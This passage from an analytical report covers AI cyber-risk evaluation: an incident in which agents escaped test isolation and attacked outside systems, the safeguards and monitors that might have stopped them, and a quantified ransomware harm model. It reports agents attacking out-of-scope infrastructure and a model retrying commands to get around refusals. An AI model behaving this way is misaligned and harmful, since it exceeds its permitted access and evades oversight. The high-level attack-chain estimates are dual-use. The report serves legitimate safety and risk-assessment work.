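OpenAI also found that its production instructions and scaffold could cut the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if that reduced each agent's chance of trying from 56% to 0.56%, about seven of 1,200 agents would still try. The real number would probably be lower, because the 56% comes from unusually hard tasks at maximum effort. Even so, one successful agent could have shared its method with the rest.

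A separate safeguard, auto-review, has a second model check risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran it on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. An attack needs several steps to succeed, so blocking most of the dangerous actions might well have stopped it. However, replaying a record cannot show what an agent would have done after the first refusal. In another OpenAI test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such refusals in 5% of runs at maximum effort, mostly by retrying a similar command.

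OpenAI also says its current monitor of written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But the monitor is newer than the incident, and OpenAI had used the incident to improve its detection of this behaviour, so catching the same case is an easy test. The page would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

Together, these results make it likely that the production safeguards would have made the attack much harder, and fairly likely that they would have stopped it. They do not justify the certainty of "would have prevented", and outsiders did not confirm that claim. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that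 OpenAI limited their review to events from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the warnings of May and June.

### Realistic tests need realistic access

To find out what an attacker could do with a model, an evaluator has to test it under the conditions an attacker would have, including internet access, plenty of time and no safeguards. Each of these conditions makes the test more dangerous, but restricting them lowers the model's score.

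Isolation is also hardest to guarantee for the models that most need testing. An evaluator who relies on a sandbox assumes that the model cannot do one of the things the test is meant to measure. OpenAI had isolated its agents, but they got out through a service they needed for their work. Astra later broke nearly half of the targets on Sandbox Bench.

Removing unsolvable tasks would eliminate one of the pressures that led agents to look outside the test environment. But evaluators cannot always tell which tasks are unsolvable, especially on a range like Zero Energy that has no planted route.

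Some safeguards make tests only slightly less realistic. Evaluators can give agents offline copies of the tools and web pages they need. They can also monitor each run and stop it only when the agent leaves the exercise, which does not lower the score for legitimate work. A classifier that blocks all hacking, however, would make the test pointless. OpenAI and Irregular are writing guidance on containing models during tests.

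Evaluators can also reduce attacks on outside systems with little effort by giving clearer instructions. In AISI's simulation, ruling out the internet more explicitly cut out-of-scope attacks by a factor of about 30. Evaluators still need containment, because such attacks occurred in two of 500 runs even with the clearer instructions, and a large evaluation may involve thousands of runs. Tests with clear instructions also don't show how the model behaves when its instructions are vague, as a customer's often are. Evaluators can study that separately in a simulation, where an attack harms nobody, but only if the model cannot tell that the network is fake.

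## Estimating expected harm from test scores

Even the most realistic test produces a score, but whoever decides on a release needs to know how much damage would follow. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, led from the research organisation SaferAI, published an attempt to quantify each step from test score to damage. They object to capability thresholds such as OpenAI's because a threshold triggers safeguards without showing how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

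For each type of attack they multiply their four components of expected harm:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

### Nine kinds of attack

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. The attacker types come from the think tank RAND's scale, which runs from hobbyists (OC1, for "operational capacity") to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

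| Level | Attacker | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Lone amateur | Phishing to divert invoice payments |
| OC2 | One to three people | Data theft with bought passwords; phishing for credentials to resell |
| OC3 | About ten professionals | Flooding a company's services with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| OC4 | Leading state institutions | Sabotage of a small power utility; sabotage of a large one |
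| OC5 | Top state cyber unit | Espionage against an arms manufacturer |

The researchers favoured attacks with a long record and dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They also dropped attacks where they expected AI to make little difference, so the average effect across the nine attacks they kept would overstate what AI adds to cybercrime as a whole.

### Ransomware against a small firm

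The paper sets out one model in full. In it, a gang of about ten people breaks in through an N-day vulnerability in a firm's internet-facing software, steals data, encrypts the firm's files and demands payment. The firm has 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10 million to $50 million. The first set of estimates is for a world in which AI gives criminals no significant help.

To estimate the number of attackers, the researchers started with about 700 ransomware affiliates, who carry out attacks with malware from a larger criminal organisation and share the ransom with it. They assumed that 200 of these affiliates are ten-person gangs and that 80 of those gangs attack firms of this size. Published figures suggested that about 40% of attackers use a second form of extortion and that 29% of break-ins start from a software flaw. Applying both percentages to the 80 gangs leaves about ten.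 The estimate falls to one gang under stricter assumptions and rises to 40 under looser ones.

The number of attempts per year was harder to estimate. A gang's working hours would allow about 150, while records of past successes implied 350. A gang that needs a ransom every month to keep its members motivated would have to make 400. The researchers chose 200, giving most weight to the working hours.

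The estimate of the gang's chance of success is based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 tactics. The gang has to succeed at every tactic in the model. Each tactic is given a probability that the gang succeeds at it after succeeding at the one before, and multiplying these probabilities gives the overall chance of success.

| Step | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
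|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and preparing tools | 100% | 100% |
| Getting in | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 25–90% |
| Exploring the network | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
| Taking the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |

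Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%. A successful attack costs the firm about $815,000, which includes $650,000 for recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom. The ransom average is that low because only about 30% of victims pay, and the researchers estimate the mean payment at $550,000. With the cost rounded to $0.8 million, expected harm is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

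As a check, they used the model to estimate criminal incomes. If every affiliate earned ransoms at the same rate as these gangs, the worldwide total would be about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. This gives some support to the product of the inputs, though an overestimate of the number of attempts could offset an underestimate of the chance of success. The check does not test the recovery costs, which make up four fifths of the damage.

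### From a benchmark score to new inputs

Experts link test scores to the risk model by estimating what each input would be if an AI model could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks that Anthropic later ran on Claude Mythos Preview, and BountyBench, which contains real flaws from schemes that pay people to report them.

Each input depends on only one benchmark. BountyBench informs the number of attackers, the number of attempts, and the chances of getting in, running code and gaining privileges. Cybench informs the damage and the chances of spreading, encrypting files and extracting payment. The experts did not re-estimate steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

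To use a score, the researchers had to convert it into a position on a ranking of tasks by difficulty. They ranked Cybench tasks by the fastest human team's solve time, and BountyBench tasks by combining four rankings from a language model. The best agent they knew of had solved five of the 47 BountyBench tasks, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. Those ranks add up to 113. Ranks 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding rank 15 would exceed 113, so the researchers treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks, so the experts were judging a model with a more orderly pattern of results than the real agent's.

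Some of the inputs are only weakly linked to the benchmarks. Neither benchmark tests phishing or negotiation, and the researchers acknowledge that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark.

The benchmarks have also become outdated quickly. The paper compares the AI of late 2025, which solved about 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted, with a "saturated" AI that can reliably solve both benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored perfectly on Cybench in April 2026, so the method can no longer use that benchmark to distinguish a new model from its predecessor.

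### Nine experts and five simulated ones

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert first worked alone, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and revised their answers. Each had to estimate ten inputs at five levels of difficulty, or 50 estimates in total, so the panel covered only the small-firm ransomware model.

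The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 cover the rest by answering as five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

Human and simulated experts both estimated the small-firm model, so it shows how well simulated experts can replace human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the inputs are multiplied, so the increase in total harm that the human experts expected could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The other eight scenarios depend on simulated experts alone, and the only available comparison suggests that they underestimate the increase relative to the human panel.

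### What the simulation produces

The researchers fit a curve to each expert's best guess and range. They use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, for probabilities and a PERT distribution for quantities. The mean of the PERT distribution is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's curves, and multiplies the values, repeating the process 100,000 times. Using one expert for each set of draws preserves the disagreements between experts, which averaging would hide.

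These are the printed results for the small-firm model, from the simulated experts:

| Most likely value | AI of late 2025 | Saturated AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 1.6% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Attackers | 12.0 | 17.7 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 215 | 250 | 1.2 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $703,000 | $761,000 | 1.1 |
| Ransom per attack | $627,000 | $625,000 | 1.0 |
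| Total harm per year | $103 million | $196 million | 1.9 |

The estimated chance of success changed most, and much of its rise probably came from very low estimates disappearing. For running code on the victim's machines, the most likely value hardly changed, from 61% to 60%, but the 5th percentile rose from 10% to 23%.

The ratios for the separate inputs multiply to about 5, but total harm rises only by a factor of 1.9. The most likely value of a product need not equal the product of the most likely values, so the ratios show which input changed most but not how much of the increase it caused.

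Because of the same problem, the small gap between the $102 million without AI and the $103 million for late 2025 doesn't show that AI added almost nothing. The first figure comes from multiplying best guesses, while the second comes from a simulation. Multiplying the best guesses for late 2025 would give a chance of success of about 11%, or 4% if success includes getting paid. The simulation's most likely value is only 1.6%, because the experts' ranges extend much further below their best guesses than above them. When the researchers compared average harm with a simulated baseline, AI of late 2025 increased it in seven of the nine scenarios, including this one.

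No single input dominates across all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest driver, because the simulated experts expected fear of the police and lack of infrastructure to hold gangs back. The models also gave no clear sign that AI would lead ransomware gangs to target large firms instead of small ones.

### Methods that stop before damage

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2025) describes an earlier method for finding the steps where AI would help an attacker most. It assembles a "basket" of representative attack chains and identifies their bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for attackers and so give defenders the best chance to disrupt them. Experts estimated the relative cost of each phase in historical attacks, and the analysis considers how the abilities that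 AI shows in safety tests could automate or simplify the work.

Suppose one phase accounts for 60% of an attack's cost and another for 5%. An AI model that halves the cost of the first phase saves the attacker 30% of the total, while a model that eliminates the cost of the second saves only 5%, however high its test score. The method can therefore show which tests deserve attention, but it does not estimate how many more attacks would follow from the lower cost.

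Murray and colleagues took their starting list of attack types from this work, and suggest that future models use non-public incident data like Google's. They also found bottlenecks. For example, the simulated experts expected AI to give little help in sabotaging a large utility until it could handle sophisticated exploits. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra have since developed such exploits, so an assessor could not reuse the late-2025 estimate for that scenario.

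*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, separates "uplift", in which AI helps a human attacker, from "autonomy", in which AI runs the attack itself. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested 13 models, seven of them open-weight, using Cybench for uplift and 32 simulated environments for autonomy. On Cybench, the models solved easier tasks quickly but failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering, and seldom recovered from a failed first try. AI agents attempted the Cybench tasks without human help, so the scores are only indirect evidence of how much a human attacker would gain.

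The researchers stopped adding models on 31 January 2026, and less than three months later Mythos Preview exceeded the ceiling they had found. The report's work on repair may stay useful for longer. In it, an AI attacker and an AI defender compete over repeated rounds, and Liu and colleagues report that this improves the defender's success at fixing flaws.

### Where safeguards, access and patching enter

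| Method | Safeguards | Access | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murray and colleagues | Left out | Assumes every attacker has full use of the model | Only in the background to the estimates without AI |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | No separate term in the cost of an attack | No separate term | One way for defenders to disrupt a bottleneck |
| Liu and colleagues | No separate term in the cyber scores | Compares open-weight and closed models | Tests automated repair, but not how soon users install it |

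Murray and colleagues suggest that safeguards could be included as one more factor, the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model. They left it out because attackers could still jailbreak even frontier models. The factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds, since a criminal stopped by the safeguards can still attack without AI. If *H*₀ is the harm without AI, *H*₁ the harm with it and *q* the probability of unrestricted use, expected harm is *H*₀ + *q*(*H*₁ − *H*₀). For an open-weight model, *q* is close to 1 for anyone with the hardware. For GPT-6 Astra, it would differ between kinds of user.

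Patching is harder to add to the model. The 60% chance of getting in applies to a firm that the gang's scan has already found to be vulnerable, so it does not depend on how many other firms have patched. Patching could still reduce the number of attempts, but the researchers judged that gangs were unlikely to run short of unpatched small firms. The model's current estimate would not change if the patch gap halved. The model also has no input for the time an attacker needs to turn a patch into an exploit, which fell from weeks to hours in the 2026 tests.

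The models also leave out defenders' use of AI, on the assumption that attackers will adopt it faster. In autumn 2026, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a similar judgement, at least for the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

### Attacks in the wild

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign that used its AI models. Murray and colleagues cite the report as evidence that attackers can get past safeguards. The report fits less well with their model of espionage, in which the AI of late 2025 reduces expected harm.

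The simulated experts lowered several inputs a little because they thought AI tools would mislead skilled spies and create extra work. These small cuts multiplied into a large fall in expected harm. The researchers also found a flaw in the estimates, which often had narrower ranges than the baseline. A narrower range that cuts off the highest values lowers the mean even if nothing about the attack has changed. One campaign cannot show how much harm AI added, but at least one group of spies evidently found the tools worth using.

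A year later, the evidence covered more ordinary intrusions. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) described attackers using software frameworks, originally written for authorised security testing, that let AI agents run attacks. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen such attacks increase in several sectors since September. Attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to other models. They reportedly used one framework, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October.

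These reports support the assumption that criminals can obtain capable AI, but they are evidence against giving the number of attempts such a small role in the ransomware model. The NCSC found that the frameworks work quickly, search exhaustively and are cheap to run at scale. The estimate of 200 attempts a year depends heavily on how many hours ten people can work, which matters much less if agents do most of the work. The frameworks are also noisy and easy to detect, so they might increase the number of attempts while lowering the chance that each succeeds. Martin gives no count of attacks that could show which effect is larger.

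The agency also said that attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. A model's score on zero-days would have predicted the harm from these attacks poorly. The victim's defences mattered more, but the ransomware model treats those as fixed.

Three weeks before the NCSC's post, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were finding far more flaws but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Both reports can be right, because AI-assisted attackers can do more damage through forgotten passwords and old flaws while exploitation of newly published flaws stays level, as it did for the Glasswing partners.

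NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but not to change their goals much. If that is right, a list of familiar attacks is a sensible place to start. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot handle an entirely new kind of attack, which has no baseline.

### The case against the numbers

Data on attacks are thin because criminals rarely publish their failures and many victims don't disclose breaches. One published count of ransomware attempts would mean that each affiliate made about 160,000 a year, so the researchers did not use it. They derived their own figure of 350 by assuming that about 10% of attempts succeed, although the success probabilities for the steps in their model multiply to 6.4%.

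Experts may also anchor on figures they have already seen. The reviewers of the baseline models received finished estimates, which could have biased their judgements towards those figures. The panel's experts revised their answers after hearing one another, so any agreement in the second round is not independent evidence. Asking them to work alone first reduces this problem but does not remove it. Experts also made simpler errors. One gave a value one third of the baseline, apparently without considering it, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

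The paper also reports its results far more precisely than its uncertainty justifies. It gives the most likely annual harm for late 2025 to a hundredth of a cent, while the 5th and 95th percentiles are $8.8 million and $1.7 billion, about 200 times apart. Even that range may be too narrow, since experts find it hard to judge rare disasters. Expected annual loss can also be the same for many small attacks as for a slight chance of a catastrophe, the kind of harm OpenAI's Critical threshold is meant to address.

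Murray and colleagues accept most of this. They advise using the models to compare risks and set priorities rather than basing decisions on the exact figures. Their main defence is that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree, which a rating such as "high" does not. They add that the nuclear power and aviation industries took decades to refine their methods.

The defence works well for individual inputs, since a reader of the NCSC's warning can change the limit on working hours and see that doubling the attempts doubles the harm. It is weaker for comparisons between scenarios, because the espionage result may have the wrong sign. Controlled studies of attack success with and without AI would provide more reliable estimates, but the researchers note that they are costly and that nobody could realistically run one on a state's most capable spies.
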